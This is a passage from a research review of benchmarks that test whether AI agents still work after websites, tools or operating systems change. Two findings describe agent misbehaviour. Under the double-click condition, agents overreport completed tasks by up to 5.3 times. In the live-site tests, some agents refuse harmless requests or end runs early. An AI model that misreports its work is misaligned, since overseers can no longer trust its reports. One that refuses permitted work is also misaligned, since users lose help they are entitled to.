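
The bottom row of the table comes from a method for collecting training runs in many designs without recording each one by hand. For each goal, language models draft a plan, and a person corrects it while using only one design. GPT-5 then follows the plan in every design, and the successful runs become training data. In a trial with 20 goals, people spent 27 seconds per goal, compared with almost two minutes to record a run by hand.

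After training on designs 1 to 5, Qwen-3 4B scored 29.7% on design 6, which it had never seen. The untrained model scored 23.0% on that design, and the agents trained on only one design scored 12.9% and 17.8%. Part of the advantage may come from the amount of training data, because five designs supply about five times as many runs as one. The same training didn't help the "thinking" variant of Qwen-3 4B, which reasons at length before it acts. It scored 27.9% on design 6, slightly below the 29.5% it scored before training.

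The content of the recordings mattered as much as the number of designs. When Qwen-3 4B was trained to imitate only the actions from all six designs, it averaged 18.5%, less than the 20.4% it scored untrained. Adding GPT-5's written reasoning raised the average to 27.4%, and also adding its plans and memory notes raised it to 37.7%. The agents trained on one design had all of this material too, so neither complete recordings nor varied designs were enough alone.

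Ishmam and Marino also give a mathematical argument for training on more designs. Let $L_v(\theta)$ be the average imitation error of an agent with parameters θ on design v. Then for an unseen design u,

$$L_u(\theta)\le\min_{v}\left\{L_v(\theta)+\mathrm{disc}(u,v)\right\}$$

The minimum is over the training designs, and disc(u, v) is the largest difference in error between designs u and v that any agent of this kind could have. The agent's error on a new design is at most its error on some training design plus the distance between the two. Training on more designs makes it more likely that one of them is close to the new design. This argument supports the direction of the results, but it can't be used to predict a score, because it concerns imitation error rather than task success and nobody can calculate the distance to a redesign before seeing it.

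Training on all six designs also made Qwen-3 4B more consistent, reducing the share of goals it solved in some designs but not in others from 75% to 64%. The 75% may not mean that the design mattered much, because an agent that succeeded at random on 20% of attempts, whatever the design, would reach 74% if it tried each goal once per design. At the trained agent's higher success rate, chance would produce 94%. Its actual 64% suggests that it had learned to solve particular goals in most designs.

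### Small changes that do more harm

*TimeWarp* tested only open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, because the researchers needed models they could train. GPT-5 successfully followed the plans it was given in 757 of 768 runs across the six designs, but it also received the expected answers, so this is little evidence of how well it would do alone. In a small trial without the human corrections, it succeeded in 60% to 70% of runs, depending on the design.

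*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 149 tasks across ten artificial websites. The agents saw both the page's code and screenshots. The table gives the percentage of checkpoints they passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. The averages cover eight models.

| Change to the site | Average | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
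| None | 54 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| Cluttered code with hidden and decoy elements | 50 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| 35% chance that an action fails | 46 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Elements resized, rotated or moved | 46 | 41.6 | 49.1 |
| Pop-ups | 43 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 31 | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| Some buttons need a double click, no notice | 26 | 28.9 | 23.4 |

Requiring a double click lowered the average agent's score by 28 points, while scattering the elements around the page lowered it by only 8, even though scattering changes the page's appearance far more. Making a third of all actions fail at random also did much less damage than the double-click rule, presumably because repeating the same click eventually works. Computer science students passed every checkpoint under all the conditions, though without a notice they needed an average of 7.7 steps instead of 7.0. Bai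 and colleagues conclude that agents rely on habits about what a click does and adapt poorly when those habits stop working.

This is the clearest evidence that the kind of change can matter more than its size. It also fits the result from the Beijing sandbox, where agents did much worse when a tool kept its name but changed its purpose. But few real websites start requiring double clicks, so the 28 points are a poor estimate of how much an ordinary redesign would lower agents' performance. A more common example would be a form that used to save each entry automatically and now needs a click on "Save".

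A written notice raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 10 points each, but it raised the weaker GLM-4.6V's score by only 0.3 points. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such notices more reliably. Under the double-click rules, the agents reported completing up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they had, so a company that relied on their reports might not notice that the site had changed.

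### Pages that fail to load

Websites also fail without anyone changing them. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the browser and the site. The proxy can decrypt and alter pages, so the researchers could add faults to existing benchmarks without modifying the agent or the site. They simulated a lost connection with a delay and an error page, a server failure with the standard error code 500, and a half-loaded page by holding back its scripts for ten seconds.

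They tested agents based on GPT-4o on 660 tasks from WebArena, 112 from REAL and 643 from WebVoyager. WebArena and REAL use replicas of websites, and WebVoyager uses 15 live sites. In a second round, they instructed the agents to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
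| Lost connection | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| with instruction to refresh | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41.0 |
| Server failure | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| with instruction to refresh | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41.0 |

After a lost connection, the agents completed 70% to 95% fewer tasks, even though the error was clearly visible. On WebArena they typically gave up, averaging about 3 steps per task, down from nearly 13. As with the tool errors in ToolMaze, agents often didn't retry until someone told them to.

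One instruction recovered nearly all the lost performance on WebVoyager, much less on WebArena, and none on REAL. On REAL, the agent took as many steps as it did without faults but completed 4 of the 112 tasks. Each benchmark used a different harness, which may explain these differences. For example, WebVoyager's harness sends the agent to Google when a page fails. This probably reduced the effect of server failures, but it can't help an agent that believes it has no connection.

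Half-loaded pages produce no error message, but a person would notice the missing pictures and buttons that don't work. On REAL, GPT-4o reloaded such pages 46 times and Qwen2.5-VL 37 times, but GPT-OSS, which reads only text, did so 15 times. Screenshots may have helped agents see that something was wrong, although in *TimeWarp* they made agents more vulnerable to redesigns. GPT-OSS may instead have reloaded fewer pages because it was the smallest of the open models in this test.

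Because the baseline scores are very low by current standards, the results show how a missing habit can ruin a weak agent's work, but not how often a current agent would refresh a page unprompted. Agents can also be trained to do this. In the 2026 version of the study, Kara and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on runs in which an agent recovered from such failures, and its recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms.

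### Frontier agents and live websites

On unaltered sites, frontier agents' success rates vary much less from site to site than those of small agents. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares six agents on ten kinds of site, including mail, shopping and housing. Claude's computer-use agent succeeded on 77.8% to 93.3% of tasks, depending on the site, and OpenAI's on 66.7% to 91.1%. The open model UI-TARS ranged from 8.9% to 71.1%. A redesign may therefore affect a frontier agent less than the large swings among small models in *TimeWarp* suggest. Claude's agent still failed more than three times as often on its worst site as on its best.

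*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering goods, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live websites. The test harness blocked the final request in each task, so no agent placed a real order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. The models score far higher on benchmarks with simulated sites, and the researchers conclude that success on those benchmarks does not transfer to live sites.

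The recorded runs suggest that much of the gap has causes other than difficulty navigating unfamiliar websites. Sites often blocked the agents with checks meant to keep out automated visitors. Some agents refused harmless requests because carrying them out would have consequences, and GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, after an average of only 13 actions per task. Six of the eight models often reached the last confirmation page and then didn't submit, which fails the user but shows that the agent could navigate the site.

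Results on Online-Mind2Web, another live benchmark, support the same conclusion. The best agent completes 97.0% of the benchmark's tasks, according to a July 2026 leaderboard by Steel.dev, which sells browser infrastructure for agents. It covers 136 sites, nearly as many as ClawBench, but Zhang and colleagues classify its tasks as read-only. The top scores on the two benchmarks come from different agents, so they are not a controlled comparison. Still, they show that an agent can navigate many real layouts, and that submitting something on such sites may be a separate difficulty.

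Neither benchmark tests the same agent on the same goals before and after a site changes. Such a test is difficult on live sites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that their constant changes make it hard to check automatically whether an agent has succeeded. For example, the correct answer to a question about a product may change along with the page. Companies that redesign their own sites can run this test more easily, since they can keep the old version and its data while they try agents on the new one.

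## Operating systems and desktop applications

Most of the changes described so far leave the agent inside one program, such as a browser or a booking system. On a different operating system, window buttons, keyboard shortcuts, file dialogs and settings menus all change, and on a phone the agent has to tap and swipe. The strongest models perform almost as well after someone renames a field, but they might still perform badly on an operating system that is new to them, such as macOS.

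Most published scores can't show whether an agent's reliability carries over to other operating systems, because they come from only one. Developers usually report results on OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 tasks that runs on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine, according to Epoch AI. Several developers of frontier models now report above-human scores on the revised edition, OSWorld-Verified, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). Epoch AI interprets a near-perfect score as evidence that a model can do simple tasks in Linux environments. Reliability on Windows, Macs and phones needs to be tested separately.

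### The same models on six platforms

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks, with 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that use a desktop computer and an Android phone together. Typical tasks are setting up a household budget or ordering two items from a shop. The agents saw only screenshots and had up to 300 steps for each single-platform task. A program graded the final state of the system, so a document that looked right on screen but had not been saved counted as a failure.

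The table shows the percentage of tasks that people and the three strongest models completed.

| | Linux | Web | Android | Windows | macOS | iOS | Desktop and phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6 | 76.9 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 75.2 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 81.3 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 41.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6 | 87.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 39.6 | 18.8 | 50.0 |

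All three models beat people on Linux, and all three did worst on iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 41 of the 48 Linux tasks but only 20 of the 48 iOS tasks. With so few tasks, its iOS score has a standard error of about 7 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.417\times 0.583}{48}}\approx 0.071$$

The standard error is 5 points for its Linux score and about 9 points for the difference between the two scores. That difference is 44 points, or about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. For Gemini 4 Argon, the difference is 77 points, or 12 standard errors. The scores in the last column are much less certain, because they are based on 12 tasks worth 8.3 points each.

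The models' ranking also changes. Gemini 4 Argon leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 10 points on Linux but trails it by 23 on iOS. As with the reversal between retail and hotel bookings, harder tasks alone can't explain the change.

Claude Opus 5.5 does better than people on Linux and Android but far worse on Apple's systems. Averaging over platforms obscures this difference, since the model's average of 68.5% is only 8.8 points below the human average of 77.3%.

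### What the human scores rule out

People's success rates ranged from 72.6% to 79.8% across the six platforms and were highest on macOS, so the Mac tasks were not simply harder for everyone. The people had basic computer skills and had not seen the tasks before. Shen and colleagues had also revised the tasks so that people would need similar numbers of steps on each platform.

They could still be harder in ways that matter more to agents. Despite the revisions, people needed an average of 89 steps for the Mac tasks and 46 for the Android tasks, and a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. We can put a rough limit on this effect. Android had the shortest tasks, so the Linux tasks took at least 46 steps and the Mac tasks were at most 1.96 times as long. If every step carries the same risk, Claude Opus 5.5's 85.4% on Linux would become no less than

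$$0.854^{1.96}\approx 0.73$$

on macOS. Its actual score was 54.2%, so on this assumption length explains at most 12 of the 31 points. The true effect could be larger, because the agents saw only their three most recent steps and may have lost track of longer tasks. One agent in a simulated bank submitted the same transfer twice, which could happen on any operating system.

The software also differed between systems. Real shops and banks are hard to use in a benchmark, so the researchers built 18 applications, including a shop, a bank and a ride-hailing service. Only 2 of the 48 Linux tasks use these applications, compared with 27 on macOS, 27 on iOS and 33 on Windows. Most of the other Linux tasks use existing programs such as LibreOffice and GIMP, which probably appear often in models' training data. Agents may do well on Linux because these programs are familiar. But new applications can't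 fully explain the weaker results on macOS, iOS and Windows, because 43 of the Android tasks and all 48 web tasks also use them, and agents did well on Android and the web.

The agents also controlled the platforms in different ways. On desktop systems they wrote short Python commands for the mouse and keyboard, on Android phones they used Android's own command language, and on iPhones they issued one structured action at a time. Comparing their scores with people's can't correct for this, because people just touch the phone. The comparison between Linux and macOS is cleaner because the agents used the same commands and had almost identical instructions on both. The Windows instructions, unlike the Linux ones, banned terminal windows, so some of the Windows gap may come from losing that shortcut.

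Familiarity with Linux could plausibly explain what remains. OSWorld runs on Linux, and anyone can copy a Linux machine thousands of times for training, whereas the macOS and iOS tasks need Apple hardware. The results of GLM-5.3, a weaker model, fit this explanation well. It completed 68.8% of the Linux tasks and 45.8% of the web tasks, which run in a browser on the Linux machine, but only 6% to 10% on each of the other four platforms. However, Qwen 3.8 Max did better on the Android tasks (31.3%) than on the Linux tasks (6.3%). The study didn't measure how much practice each model had on each system, so this explanation remains a guess.

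### Reading an iPhone's screen

Models struggle with iPhone tasks partly because they have trouble finding and tapping the controls. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 133 tasks in 26 purpose-built iPhone apps, with a limit of 50 steps. Using screenshots alone, five commercial models completed between 20% and 29% of the tasks. When models were also given the accessibility tree and extra actions, such as opening an app directly or tapping a button by its identifier, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 26.3% to 51.9% and GPT-5.4 from 20.3% to 39.8%.

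In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to order food and then post an update in a team chat. Working from screenshots, it reached the checkout, spent its remaining steps trying to switch on a payment confirmation, and never opened the chat. With the extra help, it finished the whole task in 22 steps. The operating system and the task were the same in both runs, so the first run can't have failed because the model didn't know how to order food or post a message.

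An agent may not get this help outside a test, because Apple's framework for reading the tree needs a Mac running Apple's developer software. The help also didn't benefit every model. GPT-5.4 Mini's score fell from 26.3% to 15.8% with it.

The step limit makes the problem look worse than it is. With only screenshots, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 49.4 of its 50 steps on tasks that required learning about the phone's owner, so it nearly always ran out. On tasks confined to one app, it completed 70.4% from screenshots. Frontier models can evidently operate unfamiliar iPhone apps, but slowly. *OS-Omni* allows 300 steps, so slowness is less likely to explain the low scores there.

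### Scores on the Mac

Agents had already struggled on Macs in earlier tests. *OS-SYMPHONY* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness whose components plan, check progress, look up tutorials and write code. The paper reports tests on OSWorld, on 154 Windows tasks and on 63 Mac tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | Linux | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B without the harness | 32.4 | 31.7 | 7.9 |
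| Qwen3-VL-32B with the harness | 46.9 | 45.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5-Mini with the harness | 58.1 | 62.2 | 46.0 |

The differences between Linux and Windows scores are within the noise. On macOS, GPT-5-Mini with the harness kept 79% of its Linux score and Qwen3-VL-32B kept 41%. The three benchmarks contain different tasks and the comparison includes no human scores, so the macOS tasks may be harder. But that would explain Qwen3-VL-32B's larger drop only if the tasks were especially hard for that model.

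The Windows result doesn't match *OS-Omni*, where the three strongest models scored 23 to 38 points lower on Windows than on Linux. The choice of software may explain the difference. Some of Yang and colleagues' Windows tasks come from OSWorld, while about two-thirds of *OS-Omni*'s Windows tasks use the researchers' own applications. A new operating system may matter little if the agent still works on familiar tasks in familiar programs.

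Other models did even worse on the 63 Mac tasks. Aguvis-72B, a model trained to operate screens, completed none, GPT-4o completed one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed five. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have little training data from Macs and that models struggle to hit the tiny buttons that close, minimize and enlarge a window. If the buttons were the main problem, models should do worst on tasks that involve several programs. Consistent with this, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 18% of the tasks in a single program and none of the 35 that combined two. But tasks with two programs are harder anyway, and the researchers tested neither explanation.

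Updates to macOS can also break the tests themselves. Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) wanted to reuse these 63 tasks in *MacAgentBench*, but a newer version of macOS had changed the scripting commands and layouts that the scoring programs relied on. They had to rewrite the programs, then added tasks of their own and made four variants of each, for a total of 676.

With only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, GPT-5.4 completed 58.4% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2%. Eight open models specialized in operating screens completed between 6.7% and 18.8%. Claude's score rose to 66.9% in a harness that splits the work among several agents, and to 73.7% in OpenClaw, a harness that adds shell commands, Apple's scripting language and a library of prepared skills. GPT-5.4's score rose by only about 2 points, even in OpenClaw.

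The first change of harness added 28 points to Claude Opus 4.6's score, almost as much as the 31-point gap between Linux and macOS for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. A low score on a Mac may reflect the harness as much as the model's knowledge of Macs. More tools don't help every model. Two small models failed every task in OpenClaw because they couldn't write tool calls in the format it required.

These scores have also risen quickly. *MacAgentBench* appeared in June 2026, and in August *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 69.2% on it for a model specialized for operating computers, again using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

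### New applications on Linux

A buyer who stays on Linux may still need an agent to use programs that the agent's developer never tested it on. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including the music editor MuseScore, the photo manager darktable and the reference manager Zotero. In one task, the agent has to arrange a piano piece for four instruments, add dynamics and export the score. The published examples use Linux file paths, so the benchmark mainly tests agents on new software and new tasks rather than a new operating system.

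Wei and colleagues set their results beside each model's published score on OSWorld-Verified.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | *OpenComputer* | Share kept | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 91% | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 89% | 31.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 80% | 35.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 57% | 33.1 |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 11% | 73.6 |
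| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 24% | 67.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 19% | 39.3 |

No single row can separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of difficulty. The researchers deliberately kept the more complex of their candidate tasks, and an agent had to satisfy every requirement, with an average of 6.9 checks per task, so every model's score was likely to fall somewhat.

Comparing models with similar starting scores is more informative. Qwen-3.5-27B and GUI-OWL-1.5-8B were 4 points apart on OSWorld-Verified and 27 points apart on *OpenComputer*. If the new tasks were harder by the same amount for both models, the gap should have stayed small. GUI-OWL's OSWorld score must therefore depend on something that didn't carry over to the new tasks. Kimi-K2.6 shows a milder version of this, starting slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and finishing almost 6 points behind.

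Published OSWorld scores are not strictly comparable, because developers use different step limits and sometimes count partial credit (*NorthCUA Technical Report*, 2026). But these differences are too small to explain GUI-OWL's fall. GUI-OWL would have needed a starting score of about 10%, instead of 52.3%, to have kept the same share of its score as Qwen-3.5-27B. It also scored 10.2% on *MacAgentBench*, where GPT-5.4 scored 58.4%, so two separate research teams found the same weakness.

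Either knowledge of particular programs or the ability to complete long tasks may have failed to carry over. GUI-OWL averaged 74 steps per task and Qwen-3.5-27B averaged 33. A small model may do short tasks as well as a larger one but fail at long ones, even in familiar software.

Model size, or the breadth of training that usually comes with it, explains these results at least as well as specialization does. GUI-OWL and EvoCUA are both small models made for operating screens, but Qwen-3.5-9B is a general model of about the same size, and the share it kept, 19%, lies between theirs. *Qwen-CUA*'s score on the Mac is also evidence against specialization being the only cause.

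GPT-5.4's fall from 75.0% to 68.3% may be due to scoring errors rather than unfamiliar software. Wei and colleagues' scoring programs disagreed with human judges on seven of 120 runs, or about 6%. An earlier version of the darktable checker had marked a correct run as a failure because it looked for the photo tags in a database file where darktable no longer kept them. If most of the remaining errors were also correct runs marked as failures, they could account for nearly all of GPT-5.4's 6.7-point loss, but very little of GUI-OWL's 46.6-point loss.

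## Whether training on varied environments widens transfer

Several small models lost most of their score when tested on unfamiliar desktop programs. If narrow training caused such losses, training on more varied software should reduce them. The range of situations in which it would help is less clear. Practice with fifty shopping APIs might prepare an agent for another shopping API, but not for a tool that returns nothing and gives no error message.

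The usual method comes from robotics, where engineers call it *domain randomization*. A robot that practices in a simulator with one kind of floor may slip on a real one, so engineers vary the friction, weights and textures from run to run. They hope that the real room will fall within the range the robot has practiced on. For a software agent, developers can vary tool names, descriptions, data and faults. They then look for the model parameters θ that give the highest average success:

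$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]$$

Here ξ is one version of the environment, p is the range from which the developer draws versions, and J is the agent's success rate in that version.

Suppose the action that selects a product is called "click" in half the versions of a training environment and "press" in the other half. An agent that always writes "click" fails half the time, while one that reads the tool description can succeed every time, so training favors reading the description. But training doesn't discourage reliance on anything that stays the same in every version. If every description is accurate, an agent can learn to trust them completely, however many tools it practices with.

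A test may contain new examples of a kind of change that the agent trained on, or a kind of change that was absent from its training. Success on new examples of a familiar kind is weaker evidence of transfer. Training on several website designs gave this weaker evidence when it helped a small model with a design it had not seen. Lv and colleagues' Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning also worked mainly on the kinds of change included in the training.

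### New tools in a familiar form

The largest experiment with new tools is in Apple's *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 apps with 10,472 functions in total, along with tasks and programs to check the results. Other recent collections contain 85 to 1,000 generated environments, according to *EnvSched* (2026). A strong model, GLM-5.2, solved the tasks, and the researchers trained 849 smaller models to imitate its runs on different selections of apps and tasks.

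The table shows success rates in percent before and after training on the full collection, for models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The first row gives results on four generated apps held out of training, and the other rows give results on existing benchmarks.

| Test | 9B before | 9B after | 27B before | 27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New generated apps | 1.5 | 64.0 | 20.0 | 69.8 |
| AppWorld | 26.4 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 81.5 |
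| BFCL | 39.3 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.8 | 76.8 | 80.2 | 82.3 |

These models learned only by imitating recorded runs, so imitation can produce skills that work with new tools if the runs cover enough different tools. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the gains, since training on an older collection of 335,000 simulated runs lowered the 9B model's AppWorld score from 26.4% to 20.8%.

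More apps were not always better. With 64 to 512 training tasks, the 9B model did best when all of them came from eight apps. From 4,096 tasks upward, it did best with 64 apps. Szot and colleagues summarize such results in a formula for a model's average score, on a scale where 0 is the untrained model and 1 is the best result observed:

$$\hat P=\sigma\left(c_0+c_A\log_2(A\,S\,D)\right)\cdot\sigma\left(b_0+b_T\log_2 T\right)^{\nu}$$

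A is the number of apps, S the number of starting databases per task, D the amount of data in each database, and T the number of tasks per app. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers fitted the other constants separately for each model size. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with variety, and the second determines how close the model gets to it. With the 9B model's constants, one database per task and D = 2, the ceiling is 0.67 for 8 apps and 0.80 for 64. Doubling the apps again to 128 should add less than 0.04.

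On the largest training runs, which the researchers left out when fitting the constants, the formula's average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that counted only tasks. However, because the formula multiplies A, S and D, doubling the number of apps has the same predicted effect as doubling the number of databases. The result is therefore better evidence for the benefit of variety in general than for the benefit of varied tools in particular.

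All the tests also used the same instructions as the training and the same way of looking up tools and calling them from Python, so the models had already trained with much of the interface, though not with the tools themselves. Some of the 62-point gain on the new apps may come from learning this routine, since the untrained 9B model could hardly complete any of those tasks.

Training in a single environment gives much smaller gains in others. After reinforcement learning in one of five environments, the 7-billion-parameter models in Xi and colleagues' study gained between 15 and 65 points there but only 3.4 points on average in the other four. Training in the grid world BabyAI lowered one model's score in WebShop, a shopping environment, from 28.59 to 10.25. The researchers think the agent came to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions. The list appears at every step, so nothing in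 training discouraged this.

Training on a second environment doesn't necessarily correct such a habit and can even introduce it. A model trained on the crafting game TextCraft scored 38.30 on WebShop, but 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. The choice of environment also mattered in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), where training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban preserved performance in other domains better than training on WebShop or on household tasks.

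### Practice with faults

Developers can also vary how tools fail. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model during training to make some users vague or inconsistent and some tools return errors or incomplete, misleading or redundant results. After this training, Qwen3-32B completed an average of 32.1% of tasks in six customer-service domains with similar noise, compared with 27.5% after the same kind of reinforcement learning without noise. In tests without noise, its score also rose, from 35.9% to 37.7%.

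The amount of noise in training mattered. The researchers started without any and added more only when the model did nearly as well with noise as without it, up to a limit of half the runs. When they instead put noise in every training run, the smaller Qwen3-8B completed 13.3% of noisy food-delivery tasks, compared with 16.0% after training without noise. Lv and colleagues likewise found diminishing returns from altering a larger share of runs.

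Random faults make training rewards depend partly on luck. An agent that stubbornly repeats the same call earns a reward if the fault happens to clear, and an agent that sensibly retries earns none if it persists. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) therefore fixed in advance what each training task would require. In some tasks the original tool stayed usable, so retrying could work. In others it was blocked, and the agent had to switch to an equivalent tool. In the rest, every route was blocked, and the agent was supposed to stop. Other calls still failed at random 40% of the time, returning either an error message or wrong data with no warning.

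The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 937 retail tasks and tested it on 402 others. They also tried a written memory listing alternative tools, recovery rules, and how often runs succeeded after each type of error. The next table gives success rates in percent.

| Qwen3-4B | No faults | Faults | Faults, with five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Trained | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
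| Untrained, with memory | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

With the original tools, faults lowered the untrained agent's score by 44 points. Training recovered 6 of them, the memory recovered 17 without training, and the two together recovered 21. A developer who can write down which tools substitute for which should therefore probably do that before training the agent. The memory's advantage is somewhat inflated, because it was updated with the benchmark's result after every task, and a business often doesn't learn so quickly whether an agent succeeded. In a separate test on all 1,339 tasks, the memory raised success from 23.2% to 41.6% with these updates and to 37.8% without them.

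The agent had trained on all these kinds of fault, but training helped much less in other domains. Without the memory, training added 2.7 points on airline tasks, 1.5 on BFCL and 0.9 on telecom tasks, and none of these gains was clearly larger than chance would produce. Training probably didn't teach the agent when to stop, because the reward gave no credit for stopping when a task was impossible.

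### Kinds of change left out of training

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing general adaptability. The benchmark, named RobustBench-TC in an earlier version, applies 22 types of change to 199 short tasks. Each type is based on a verified bug report or a published study. In one report, a user's typo ended up in a tool name, and the program crashed because no tool had that name.

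The researchers group the changes by where they enter the agent's loop. Observation changes alter the text the agent reads, for example by adding typos to a request. Action changes add confusing tools, such as one with the same name as an existing tool but the wrong arguments. Reward changes add misleading names or descriptions, often about a tool's cost or speed. Transition changes make the first call return an error.

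The next table shows by how many percentage points the changes reduced accuracy. The first column of numbers is calculated from the published scores of 21 models. The other columns are for one model, Qwen2.5-3B, before reinforcement learning, after reinforcement learning on clean examples, and after reinforcement learning on altered examples.

| Group | 21 models | Before | Clean training | Varied training |
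|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Action | 15 | 19.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Reward | 41 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Transition | 29 | 23.7 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The 41-point difference partly reflects a strict scoring rule. In one example, the user asked for the capital of Brazil, and the researchers had added a tool called `cou_info.cap` beside the original `country_info.capital`. The model called the original, which presumably still worked, but only the new tool counted as correct. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the unaltered tasks include 51 that the Action and Reward groups leave out.

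Larger models' scores did not reliably drop less. LoopTool's drop on Transition changes grew from 30 points with 8 billion parameters to 40 with 32 billion, and Qwen3's grew from 29 to 38 between the same sizes. But the open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the only commercial model was OpenAI's older o4-mini, so these results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

Zhou and colleagues' training recipe, ToolRL-DR, applies domain randomization by replacing all the clean training examples with altered ones from the first three groups. It deliberately leaves out Transition changes, yet the loss from those changes was 23.1 points, about 27% less than the 31.5 points after clean training. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that some robustness carried over to a kind of change that was absent from the training data.

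The "Before" column suggests a more modest interpretation, that varied training mainly avoided the damage clean training did. Before any of this training, the model lost only 23.7 points. Clean training made it worse at handling errors, as imitation did to the agents in the Beijing sandbox. Accuracy after an error was 37.1% before training, 32.3% after clean training and 41.2% after varied training. Varied training's 4-point gain over the untrained model is about the same as its gain on unaltered tasks.

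Persistence seems to be what carried over. In the 1,194 Transition tests, the model gave up after the error 380 times with clean training and about 240 times with varied training, but wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. Retrying helps in a test where every error disappears after the first call. When a timeout could recur up to three times, the clean-trained model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

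A second experiment left out the Reward group instead. Accuracy on Reward changes was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on Observation and Action changes, and 30.3% when the researchers included Reward changes in a training set of the same size. Training on the other kinds of change therefore produced a little over a third of the gain achieved by including Reward changes. Varied training also included Action changes, but the loss from them stayed the same, so training on a kind of change doesn't guarantee improvement on it. These experiments used one small model and short tasks, so they show that partial transfer is possible, but not how much to expect in a larger agent.

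### From Linux programs to Windows

Moving to another operating system changes many things at once. In *ComputerSD*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on OSWorld's Linux tasks, except those that use Chrome or several applications. They then tested the models on the excluded tasks and on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of Windows tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

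| Model and training | Trained applications | Omitted categories | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 40.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 |
| Reward for success only | 48.2 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| ComputerSD | 47.5 | 27.5 | 24.5 |
| EvoCUA-8B, before this training | 47.3 | 31.6 | 24.4 |
| Reward for success only | 52.2 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| ComputerSD | 55.7 | 35.4 | 27.8 |

Both methods used the same tasks but gave the models different feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a whole run if it succeeds. ComputerSD adds feedback on each step. A second model compares the screen before and after an action, scores the action and writes advice. The training program then calculates how the advice would have changed the probability of each word the agent wrote, and raises or lowers those probabilities accordingly. It gives less weight to changes that conflict with the score. The agent gets no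 advice during testing.

With ComputerSD, both models gained between 3 and 5 points on the omitted categories and on Windows. Chance variation between test runs could produce a standard error of up to 3 points in each difference on the omitted categories, so no single result is conclusive, but all four differences were positive. With a reward for success alone, both models scored slightly lower on the omitted categories, well within the noise, and only Qwen3-VL-8B improved on Windows.

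Better feedback can therefore widen transfer a little without additional environments, but the better of the two models still completed only 27.8% of the Windows tasks.

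## What deployment logs predict

The tests described so far mostly used tasks that researchers chose. Developers also have *deployment logs*, records of what a model or agent did for real users. The logs contain requests, files and tool replies, including kinds that nobody would think to put in a benchmark. But they record past conditions, so they help developers judge reliability with unfamiliar tools only if behavior under those conditions predicts behavior under new ones.

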